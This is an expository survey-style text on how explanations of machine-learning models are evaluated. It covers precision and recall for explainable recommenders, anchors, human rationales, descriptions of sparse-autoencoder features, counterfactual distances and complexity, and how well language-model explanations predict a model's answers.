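Suppose a user receives 10 recommendations, 9 of which are explainable, and 300 films in the catalogue are explainable for this user. Precision is 0.9 and recall is 9/300 = 0.03. Recall is low because a list of ten can't reach more than 10/300 ≈ 0.033. For a single user, recall is precision multiplied by a constant (here 10/300), so both metrics rank two recommenders the same way if the recommenders use the same neighbours and list length. The rankings can differ when the metrics are averaged over users, because average recall (MER) gives more weight to users with few explainable items.

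Precision and recall both depend on the threshold θ. If a higher θ leaves only 20 explainable films, 5 of which are on the user's list of ten, precision falls to 0.5 and recall rises to 0.25, even though the list is the same.

### The MovieLens results

Abdollahi and Nasraoui tested their method on MovieLens, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. During training, they added a term that pulls the numbers representing a user and an explainable film closer together. The parameter λ sets the strength of this pull, and λ = 0 turns it off. They used ten neighbours and θ = 0.

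Precision was already 0.9932 at λ = 0, meaning that fewer than one in a hundred recommendations lacked an explanation. The new term could therefore add at most 0.0068, and precision rose to 0.9964 at λ = 0.05. With a threshold this low, almost any film a recommender is likely to suggest will pass.

The recall figures don't fit the paper's claim that a stronger pull (a larger λ) improves both measures. Recall rises steadily from 0.0091 at λ = 0.01 to 0.0133 at the strongest setting, but the printed value at λ = 0 is 0.0525, higher than all the others. With the same neighbours and list length, recall could not have dropped so far between λ = 0 and λ = 0.01. A user's recall falls only if unexplainable films replace explainable ones in the list, so the average drop can be no larger than the share of unexplainable recommendations afterwards. That share was 0.0061, but the table shows a drop of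 0.0434. The printed average of the recall column, 0.0158, is also wrong, since its six values average 0.0181. A misprint seems likely, but until somebody reruns the experiment, the table does not support the claim about recall.

Even correct values would describe the recommendations rather than the explanations. A recommender that picked films at random from those the neighbours had rated would have a perfect MEP. The measure also doesn't test faithfulness, because the model may have chosen a film for reasons unrelated to the neighbours in the explanation.

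### Weighted and rank-aware versions

MEP treats a film rated by one neighbour the same as a film rated by all ten. Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021), in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, therefore weight each recommended item by how explainable it is. Their explanations take the form "because you liked *Scarface*", so they look for similar items instead of similar users. An item's explainability is the fraction of its 20 most similar items that the user has already watched or listened to. Weighted MEP is the average of these fractions over the recommended items.

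On MovieLens, the explainable model had an MEP of 0.93 but a weighted MEP of only 0.36. That means 93% of the recommended films had at least one similar film in the user's history, but for the average recommendation, only about 7 of 20 similar films were in that history. An ordinary model without the explainability term scored 0.92 and 0.35. On Last.fm, a music dataset in which the average user has played very few of the artists, the explainable model scored 0.26 and 0.05, so the average recommendation had about one similar artist in the user's history.

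Damak and colleagues also prove that weighting training by explainability adds a bias against items that users have had little chance to see. A user can't have watched a film that no platform has shown them, and its absence from their history makes similar films look harder to explain.

The order of the list matters too, since users may never reach the last item. Coba, Symeonidis and Zanker (2019), in *Personalised Novel and Explainable Matrix Factorization*, propose a score called E-nDCG. They first add up the stars that a user's neighbours gave a film, counting only ratings above a chosen level. Ten four-star and 23 five-star ratings give 155 (the paper prints 159). They then combine the films on the list:

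E₁ + E₂/log₂ 2 + E₃/log₂ 3 + E₄/log₂ 4 + …,

where Eᵢ is the explainability of the film in position i. Finally, they divide by the value the list would have if every neighbour had given every film the top rating.

With ten neighbours and a five-star scale, a film can score at most 50. A list of four films with scores of 50, 25, 10 and 0 has an E-nDCG of 0.52, which falls to 0.32 if the order is reversed. MEP is 0.75 in both cases. The formula for E-nDCG gives the first and second positions the same weight because log₂ 2 = 1, so swapping the top two films doesn't change the E-nDCG.

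Coba and colleagues compared three versions of matrix factorization on two MovieLens datasets, one with 100,000 ratings and one with a million. All values are percentages. Novelty is a rank-aware score of how much the recommended films differ from those the user already knows.

| Ratings | Version | MEP | E-nDCG | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Plain | 80.3 | 30.5 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | Favouring novel films | 89.5 | 33.7 | 25.6 |
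| 100,000 | Favouring explainable films | 98.5 | 46.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | Plain | 93.6 | 48.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 million | Favouring novel films | 95.9 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| 1 million | Favouring explainable films | 99.8 | 58.7 | 7.4 |

On the larger dataset, favouring novel films raises MEP but lowers E-nDCG. More of the recommended films have some support among the neighbours, but the support is weaker or the supported films appear further down the list. Favouring explainable films lowers novelty on both datasets, because films that many neighbours have rated tend to be popular.

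On the same 100,000 ratings, plain matrix factorization has an MEP of 80% in Coba and colleagues' paper and 99% in the 2016 paper. Part of the gap is probably because Coba and colleagues count only positive ratings from neighbours, but they also used a different model size and data split. MEP values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definition of "explainable" and the experimental settings match.

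They also ran a study in which 73 people repeatedly chose one of three films after seeing only summaries of other users' ratings. Raising the mean rating from 2.9 to 3.6 multiplied the odds of choosing a film by about 16, while raising the number of ratings from 290 to 2,970 multiplied them by only 1.7. MEP depends on whether enough neighbours have rated a film and doesn't use the mean. E-nDCG includes the stars, but a sum of stars grows tenfold with ten times as many ratings and by only a quarter when the mean goes from 2.9 to 3.6. Participants cared more about the mean. The study measured which summaries persuade people to choose a film, not whether people understood why the system had recommended it.

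### How researchers use these measures now

In *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, Son and Bolton (2025) describe MEP and MER as common measures for evaluation without users, but define precision as the number of purchased items included in the explanations divided by the number of recommended items. A film that all ten neighbours have rated but the user never bought would count under the 2016 definition but not under this one. Published values are therefore comparable only when they use the same formula.

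Son and Bolton object that the two measures record only whether an explanation exists, and ignore its content. They propose checking both claims in a sentence such as "This film has a feature you may like": whether the film has the feature, and whether the user likes it. Each check yields a hit rate H (how often the system mentions a feature when it should) and a false-alarm rate F (how often it mentions one when it shouldn't). When H is at least as large as F, they combine the two as

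A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)).

An A′ of 0.5 means that the system can't distinguish right features from wrong ones, and 1 is perfect. With a hit rate (H) of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.2, A′ is 0.91. If the film has the feature but the user dislikes it, the strict version counts the feature as a false alarm, while the lenient version counts it as a hit. The strict version suits expensive purchases, where a half-true explanation can do more harm.

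Other recent work uses different measures. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) compares explanation methods by deletion and insertion, two tests of faithfulness. The survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) lists measures including scores for paths that link a user to an item in a database, the overlap between generated and reference texts, and users' trust.

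### Rules and highlighted words

Outside recommender systems, precision and recall refer to other pairs of sets:

| What is assessed | Precision | Recall or its nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for a model's output | Share of the inputs fitting the rule that get this output | Coverage: share of all inputs that fit the rule |
| Highlighted words | Share of the highlighted words that people also marked | Share of the words people marked that the explanation highlights |
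| A description of an internal feature | Share of the inputs fitting the description on which the feature fires | Share of the inputs on which the feature fires that fit the description |

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees a model's output, whatever the values of the other features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. The user sets a minimum precision, such as 0.95, and the method searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet this minimum.

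For the lender's refusal, suppose again that each of the five features takes either the applicant's value or the reference value, with equal probability. The model refuses 11 of the 32 equally likely combinations.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Share of refusals that fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is £30,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Income is £30,000 and debt is £12,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

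With a minimum precision of 0.95, the anchor is the rule with two conditions. Adding a condition never raises coverage. The last column is recall in the usual sense, which differs from coverage because the denominator of coverage also includes applicants who get the loan. A rule that fitted all 11 refusals and no other applicants would therefore have a coverage of only 0.34.

An anchor's precision also depends on the inputs used to estimate it. The two-condition rule is wrong for applicants whose other features add 2 points or more, but none of the 32 combinations describes such an applicant.

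For text, researchers often compare the words an explanation highlights with those that people mark as their reasons, called human rationales. If people mark four words and the explanation highlights six, including three of those four, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.75. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.6. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the three shared words by the seven words in either set, giving 0.43. IoU-F1 counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, so this one would fail. If the explanation dropped two of the wrong words, its IoU would rise to 0.6 and it would pass. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes how well the explanation's scores rank marked words above unmarked ones across all possible cut-offs.

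All of these measure plausibility. If a model decides for bad reasons, a faithful explanation of its decision should have low overlap with human rationales.

People also disagree about their reasons. Suppose three people mark the words that make a restaurant review negative. The first marks "slow" and "rude", the second "rude" and "overpriced", and the third only "rude". A majority vote keeps only "rude", so an explanation that marks the same words as the first person has a precision of 0.5.

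*Disagreeing Rationales* examines this problem in two datasets of online comments labelled for hate speech or offensive language. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the English dataset, where three people annotated each post, alpha was 0.49 for the marked words. In the Portuguese dataset, two experts reached 0.62 for the words and 0.75 for whether a comment was offensive. A single set of "correct" words therefore leaves out much of what the annotators considered important.

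The researchers trained models to attend to the words that people had marked, then compared the models' explanations with human rationales. On the English data, a model trained with randomly sampled words as rationales had the highest IoU-F1, 0.557, compared with 0.539 for the same method trained on the majority's words. The difference may be noise, since they used a single random seed, and the model trained on the majority's words had the higher AUPRC, 0.753 to 0.681. On the Portuguese data, the model trained on random words did much worse, with an IoU-F1 of 0.373 compared with 0.716.

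The measures can also rank models in opposite orders. With another training method on the English data, training on the words that a majority of annotators had marked gave an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while training on every word that at least one annotator had marked gave 0.495 and 0.239. Reporting only one measure could therefore make either version look far better.

### Describing what a neuron or internal feature responds to

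A neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, for every input, and it "fires" when that number is high. Many neurons fire for several unrelated reasons, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. These patterns are called internal features. There are often tens of thousands of them, so researchers usually use a language model to write a short description of each feature, such as "texts about debt", based on examples on which it fires. This description is an explanation, and researchers can test how well it predicts when the feature fires.

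Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 1,000 texts. Its description, "texts about debt", fits 100 texts, and the feature fires on 18 of these. The description's recall is 18/20 = 0.9, but its precision is only 18/100 = 0.18. Someone who used this feature to find texts about debt would miss 82 of the 100.

To save money, researchers often test a description on a balanced sample, for example the 20 texts on which the feature fires and 20 random others. The description fits 82 of the 980 other texts, or 8.4%, so it should fit about 1.7 of the 20 random ones. Precision now appears to be 18/19.7 ≈ 0.91.

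| Measure | All 1,000 texts | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Intersection over union | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the description correctly predicts whether the feature fires. It is high in both columns, but it is useless on the full set, because a description that fits no text would have an accuracy of 0.98.

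A balanced sample can still be used to estimate precision if one corrects for how rarely the feature fires. The description fits 90% of the firing texts and 8.4% of the others. Applying these rates to the actual 20 firing and 980 non-firing texts gives 18 and 82 texts that fit, and so a precision of 0.18. With only 20 non-firing texts in the sample, however, the estimate would be very rough. The corrected precision would be 0.27 if one of them fit the description and 0.11 if three did.

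Some researchers swap the two roles. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts with a human-defined concept and looks for internal features that detect it. Precision is then the share of a feature's firings on which the concept is present, which the table above calls recall. The paper also notes that a group of features can have lower precision than any of its members. If two features fire correctly on the same 40 inputs, and each fires wrongly on 10 inputs where the other doesn't fire, each has a precision of 0.8, but together they fire on 60 inputs and have a precision of 0.67.

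### Sanity checks for the measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to score such descriptions. Their first example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The description "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, and "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision. Only "pet" has an intersection over union of 1.

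In one of the most common evaluations, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. An overly broad description such as "animal" gets full marks because nobody looks at the animals that don't activate the neuron, such as a bear.

They turned the example into two checks. Both start with the correct list of inputs that fit a neuron's description:

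- The missing labels test randomly removes about half of the inputs from the list, as if the description were too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the description were too broad.

A good measure should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues normalized every measure to a range from 0 to 1 and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001. They applied the checks to neurons from image and language models in eight settings, and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table shows the percentage of real neurons for which the score dropped.

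| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fail |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | Pass |
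| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Pass |

Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the list of activations and the list of labels, also passed. None of the other measures did.

Most of the failures come from neurons that fire rarely. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on all other inputs. If a neuron fires on one of 10,000 texts and a description fits that text and one other, precision is 0.5. But the description is right about 9,998 of the 9,999 other texts, so balanced accuracy is 0.99995. In the simulations, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test for neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs. Sparse autoencoder features usually fire far less often, because they are trained to fire rarely.

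Correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails on a top-and-random sample, which has 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 random ones. This sample contains so many firing inputs that correlation is close to recall, the same effect as in the debt example.

Oikarinen and colleagues also scored correct and incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They then measured how well each metric separated the correct descriptions from the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Precision reached 0.80, although it had failed one of the checks, and recall reached only 0.67. A drawback of cosine similarity is that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The researchers consider passing both checks necessary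 but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

Some evaluations ask a language model to write new texts that fit the description, then check whether the feature fires on them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likens this to precision, because a description that is too broad leads to texts on which the feature doesn't fire. A description that covers only part of what the feature responds to can still score well, because the generated texts don't test the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues reach the same conclusion and advise against relying on generated inputs alone.

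### When the texts cannot reveal the mistake

A measure that passes both checks still can't detect errors that never occur in the test data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score but will mislead anyone who applies it to other texts.

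Dugan and colleagues' detector decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text, using only internal features whose descriptions score above a threshold. A teacher could see that it flagged an essay because of, say, the word "thorough". To check the descriptions, the researchers asked language models to turn some of them into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns, and compared the matches with the texts on which the features fired. About half of the descriptions tested had an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers call this check informal, but its results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the descriptions have high precision as well as high recall.

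They also tested whether the descriptions identify what influences the detector. A language model rewrote documents to remove only what one description mentions, and the researchers compared the resulting change in the detector's output with the change they expected from the feature's importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a broad mixture of texts. Overly broad descriptions could contribute to this gap, because the rewriting may remove phrases that never activated the feature.

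The choice of texts also determines which features get a score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the number of features the researchers could evaluate varied with the corpus, which introduces a small selection bias.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a problem with small random samples that is the opposite of the problem with balanced ones. Suppose a feature fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of a corpus. A small random sample will probably contain neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" then correctly predicts that the feature never fires in the sample, and so does any other description of something equally rare. Accuracy is perfect, but recall can't be calculated because the feature never fires in the sample.

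DAME tests a description of a feature by giving a language model three texts, on which the feature's activation is low, medium and high. The language model must order the texts by activation, using only the description. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. In a test with 80 artificial features, DAME scored the correct description higher than one that confused medium with high activation for all 80. A method that predicts activations on a fixed scale did so for 67 features, and methods that only check whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

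The three-way comparison tests every feature on texts that activate it, but it can still overrate a broad description of a rare feature, for the same reason that a balanced sample can. In the debt example, the description fits only 8.4% of the texts that don't activate the feature, so most randomly chosen texts of that kind would not reveal the mistake. DAME's score should therefore come with an estimate of precision on ordinary text.

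Zhang and Wang used DAME on more than 600 sparse autoencoders. In each, they compared the dominant features, the quarter that contribute most to the total activation, with the rest. The language model ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the dominant features and 64.1% of the time for the others. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. An unweighted average over all features would therefore slightly overstate how well the descriptions fit the dominant ones.

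### Two good descriptions of a badly divided concept

Precision and recall assess one description at a time, so they can miss faults that are visible only when two features are compared. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for experts to inspect the 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9b. One feature fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another fired only on "state". Each description was faithful, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", and there is no sensible reason to divide the words this way.

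Someone who relied on the first description would expect the feature to fire on "state", and when it didn't fire, would wrongly conclude that the text didn't contain the word. Precision calculated on ordinary text could reveal this error. If a quarter of all "sta" words were "state", the description "words that start with sta" would have a precision of 0.75. In a balanced sample, few of the random texts would contain "state", so precision would look almost perfect. Even a precision of 0.75 wouldn't show that another feature was firing on "state" instead.

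Three experts used the tool for about two hours each. They labelled between 138 and 168 features or pairs by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. They found that arbitrary splits were rare, affecting between 18 and 57 features. Features that fired on texts with no recognizable pattern were a much more common problem, making up almost half of the total.

Automatic scores were bad at finding these patternless features. Kim and colleagues created a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model. A baseline that used only thresholds on automatic scores recognized 10% of the patternless features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three experts each recognized between 67% and 87%. However, they did worse than the baseline at identifying features with good descriptions, and their overall scores were only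 slightly higher (0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36). Combining their judgments raised the score to 0.62. All these figures measure agreement with one researcher's reading of the categories.

Zhang and Wang propose a standard for the whole set of features, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. Ideally, each feature would represent one concept and each concept would have one feature. They derive five criteria:

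- No two features represent the same concept.
- The features cover all the relevant concepts.
- No feature mixes unrelated concepts.
- Every feature is in use.
- Only a few features are active on any one input, so that a person can take them in.

The precision and recall of a description mainly bear on the third criterion. A set of features can do well on it and still violate the first, as a pair found by Zhang and Wang shows. One feature fired on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, so separate descriptions would make them look unrelated. Yet when they fired, both features added nearly the same thing to the network's activity. Artificially adding one feature's contribution made the model favour a particular word in 15 of 18 test prompts, and adding the other's made it favour the same word in 16.

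Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Among pairs of features that add similar things to the network's activity, in 21.5% the two features fired in largely separate places, and in another 15.3% one feature fired mostly where the other did.

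## How easily a change that flips the label can be found

The refused applicant would get the loan with another £15,000 of income. Researchers sometimes judge a model or an explanation by how easily someone can find such a counterfactual. "Easily" can mean that only a small change is needed, that a computer finds the change quickly, or that a person can find or predict it. A change that meets one of these criteria often fails another. A small change shows that the decision was close, but the decision may still be hard to understand. If an image lies close to a neural network's decision boundary, for example, altering a few pixels can flip the label in a way nobody could foresee. The size of the change also varies between applicants judged by the same points table. An applicant who scores −11 needs one more point, and an applicant who scores −16 needs six.

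### The size of the smallest change

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, define a counterfactual as the cheapest change that produces a requested output:

minimize cost(change), subject to model(changed input) = requested output.

The answer depends on how we measure the size of a change. The table compares five ways for the applicant to gain the missing six points. We assume that applicants typically differ by £20,000 in income, £8,000 in debt, £2,000 in savings and four years in the job.

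| Change | Features changed | Pounds | Typical differences, added up | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £15,000 more | 1 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pay off £12,000 of debt | 1 | 12,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Save another £12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay 12 more years in the job | 1 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Earn £10,000 more and pay off £4,000 | 2 | 14,000 | 1 | 0.71 |

The number of changed features, called the Hamming distance, produces a four-way tie. Counting pounds favours debt or savings, and adding up typical differences favours the pay rise. The straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of squares, favours the combination. Many software packages default to one of the last two measures or a similar one, but Artelt and colleagues stress that the right measure depends on the application.

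The nearest counterfactual may also be useless. A plausible counterfactual describes a case that could occur. If the form asks for annual and monthly income, a counterfactual that raises only the annual figure is short, but no real applicant could match it because the two figures contradict each other. An actionable counterfactual is one the person can carry out. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and twelve more years in the job won't help someone who needs a loan now. Artelt and colleagues also list robustness, which means the change still works after the lender updates the model. If the pass mark rises to −9, the lender will again refuse an applicant who followed the advice and earned exactly £15,000 more.

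Each of these conditions rules out some changes, so adding one cannot reduce the smallest distance. Two published distances are comparable only if they use the same distance function and conditions. That is rare, since Dembinsky and colleagues list a 2024 review that found 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone.

### Finding the smallest change by sorting

For some models, a computer can find the smallest change that flips the label with very little computation. Suppose a model has four yes-or-no inputs with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its score is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on, and the label is "approve" if the score is 5 or more. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 9. Switching off the first, second or third input lowers the score to 5, 6 or 7, and switching on the fourth raises it to 10, so no single change flips the label. Switching off the first two lowers the score to 2, which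 flips it. The smallest flip therefore has a Hamming distance of 2.

To find the smallest flip, the computer lists how much each change lowers the score (4, 3, 2 and −1), sorts the list from largest to smallest, and makes the changes in that order until the label flips. No other set of k changes can lower the score by more than the top k, so if the top k don't flip the label, no set of k changes will. With 50 inputs, the computer sorts 50 numbers instead of searching through about 10¹⁵ combinations. There can be more than one smallest flip. Here, switching off the first and third inputs, or the second and third, also works.

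### Interpretability as computational difficulty

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned this kind of difficulty into a definition. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. They study three main questions:

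- **Minimum change required:** can changing at most k inputs flip the label? In the example, the answer is yes for k = 2 and no for k = 1.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** do the values of at most k inputs guarantee the label, whatever the other inputs are? In the example, any two of the first three inputs guarantee approval, but no single input does.
- **Counting completions:** given the values of some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If the first input is on, the answer is 7 of 8.

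They answer these questions for linear classifiers, multilayer neural networks and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which branches may rejoin but no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
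| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is polynomial if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and input. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no polynomial method finds one in every case unless P = NP, which complexity theorists generally doubt. For a coNP-complete problem, the "no" answers are the ones that are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a solution is hard. #P-complete problems, which require counting the solutions, are probably harder still.

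Networks are never easier than trees or linear classifiers, which agrees with the common view that networks are less interpretable. But which of the other two is easier depends on the question.

The minimum change is easy to find for both. In a tree, the computer works upwards from the leaves. At each question, it takes the smaller of two numbers: the changes needed on the branch the input follows, or one more than the changes needed on the other branch.

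A minimum sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear classifier than for a decision tree. In a linear classifier, the least favourable value of each free input is easy to see, so ranking the inputs by importance works again. In a tree, the chosen inputs must block every path to the opposite label, meaning that each such path must conflict with at least one of their values. An input that blocks many paths may still be a bad choice if two others together block every path. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

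Counting is easier for trees than for linear classifiers. For a tree, the computer again works upwards from the leaves, averaging the two branches wherever the input is free. For a linear classifier, it has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem. This is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers. Fifty weights between 1 and 10 have at most 501 different totals, and a program can keep track of how many combinations lead to each. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

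Shallow and deep networks also differ, although the proof uses a finer theory and relies on an unproven assumption about that theory. Among networks whose weights have limited precision, those with 6 layers are more interpretable by this definition than those with 36. The theorem applies only when the gap in depth is large, so it doesn't show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than those with 7.

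These results describe how the work grows for the worst models in a class. A particular network with four inputs is still easy to analyse by trying all 16 possibilities. The results also measure the work relative to the size of the model, which can hide a large difference. Take a model that approves if at least 26 of 51 yes-or-no inputs are on. A linear classifier can represent it with 51 equal weights. A decision tree needs at least 2²⁶ leaves, or about 67 million, because every path must test at least 26 inputs to settle the majority. Finding the minimum change counts as polynomial for both, since the work is measured against each model's own size. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people.

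### Later theorems and practical solvers

Small changes to the kind of explanation sought can make it much easier or harder to find. A sufficient reason is minimal if it no longer guarantees the model's output once any part is dropped, and minimum if no other sufficient reason is shorter. If a model approves whenever A is on, or B and C both are, then "B and C" is minimal but not minimum, because "A" is shorter. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a simple algorithm finds a minimal reason for a decision tree, but finding a minimum one is hard.

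A guarantee that holds only with high probability can be harder to compute than one that always holds, even though it should be easier to meet. Suppose a model approves unless A is on and B is off, and the input has both on. With nothing fixed, a random input is approved with probability 3/4. Fixing A lowers this to 1/2, and fixing B as well raises it to 1. Because fixing another true fact about the input can lower the probability, a search that drops one fact at a time may stop at a set of facts when a smaller subset would also meet the guarantee.

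*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that this problem disappears for explanations of a whole model, which average over all inputs. In the example, the average chance that two inputs sharing the fixed values get the same label rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with A fixed and 1 with both fixed. A computer can therefore find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset supplies the inputs. The same task is NP-hard for a single prediction, so by this standard a whole model can be easier to explain than one of its decisions.

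Other additions make the minimum change harder to find. Artelt and colleagues collected results showing that the problem becomes NP-complete for ensembles of linear classifiers, and for a single linear classifier if a neural network judges which inputs are plausible. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one for neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees or nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

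That theorem concerns a score that adds the error in the output to the weighted size of the change. If size is the number of changed inputs, any change that reaches the requested output is at most n times as large as the smallest such change, where n is the number of inputs. An exponential gap can therefore arise only where reaching the requested output is hard. For a lender whose model approves many applicants, finding some change that flips the label is trivial.

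Programs often do well in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) lists methods that translate questions about random forests and boosted trees into logical constraints and pass them to general-purpose solvers. The algorithm for shortest sufficient reasons in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) appeared effective on fifteen datasets. Most software for counterfactuals uses heuristics, which look for a change that flips the label but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. Artelt and colleagues consider heuristics reasonable for many purposes and call for more research on average cases. They also point out that most of the theorems assume discrete inputs, so much less is known about continuous features such as income.

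A heuristic search gives only an upper limit on the smallest distance. If it finds a flip that changes three features, changing one might be enough, and if it finds no flip, one may still exist. A model can then appear more robust than another just because the search works badly on it. Anyone who reports a distance should name the search program and its time limit, and state whether the program proved that no smaller change works.

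### Asking people to predict or produce a flip

Only tests with people can measure how hard it is for people to find a change that flips the label. A person would need hours to sort a thousand weights that a computer sorts in an instant, but a loan officer may know from experience that a higher income would have changed the decision. Experimenters can ask participants to predict the output for a changed input, as in Slack and colleagues' what-if task and Lage and colleagues' counterfactual tasks, or to produce such a change themselves.

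A change meant to flip the label should be scored on whether it works and on how much larger it is than the smallest change that would work. Without the second score, a change as large as "earn a million pounds" would get full marks if it flipped the label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports this problem in language models that were asked to change an input so that they would decide differently. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary, so they revealed little about where the decision boundary lay. When the models were explicitly asked for minimal changes, smaller changes worked less often.

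### Predicting a language model from its explanation

Researchers usually test a written explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

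They used a language model to write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation, then asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They computed two scores from the questions for which it implied one:

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's / questions with an implied answer,

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

If an explanation implies an answer to 6 of 10 questions and 5 of those answers match, its precision is 0.83. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can have perfect precision, but its generality will be low.

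On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.02), so training models to please their readers may not make them more predictable.

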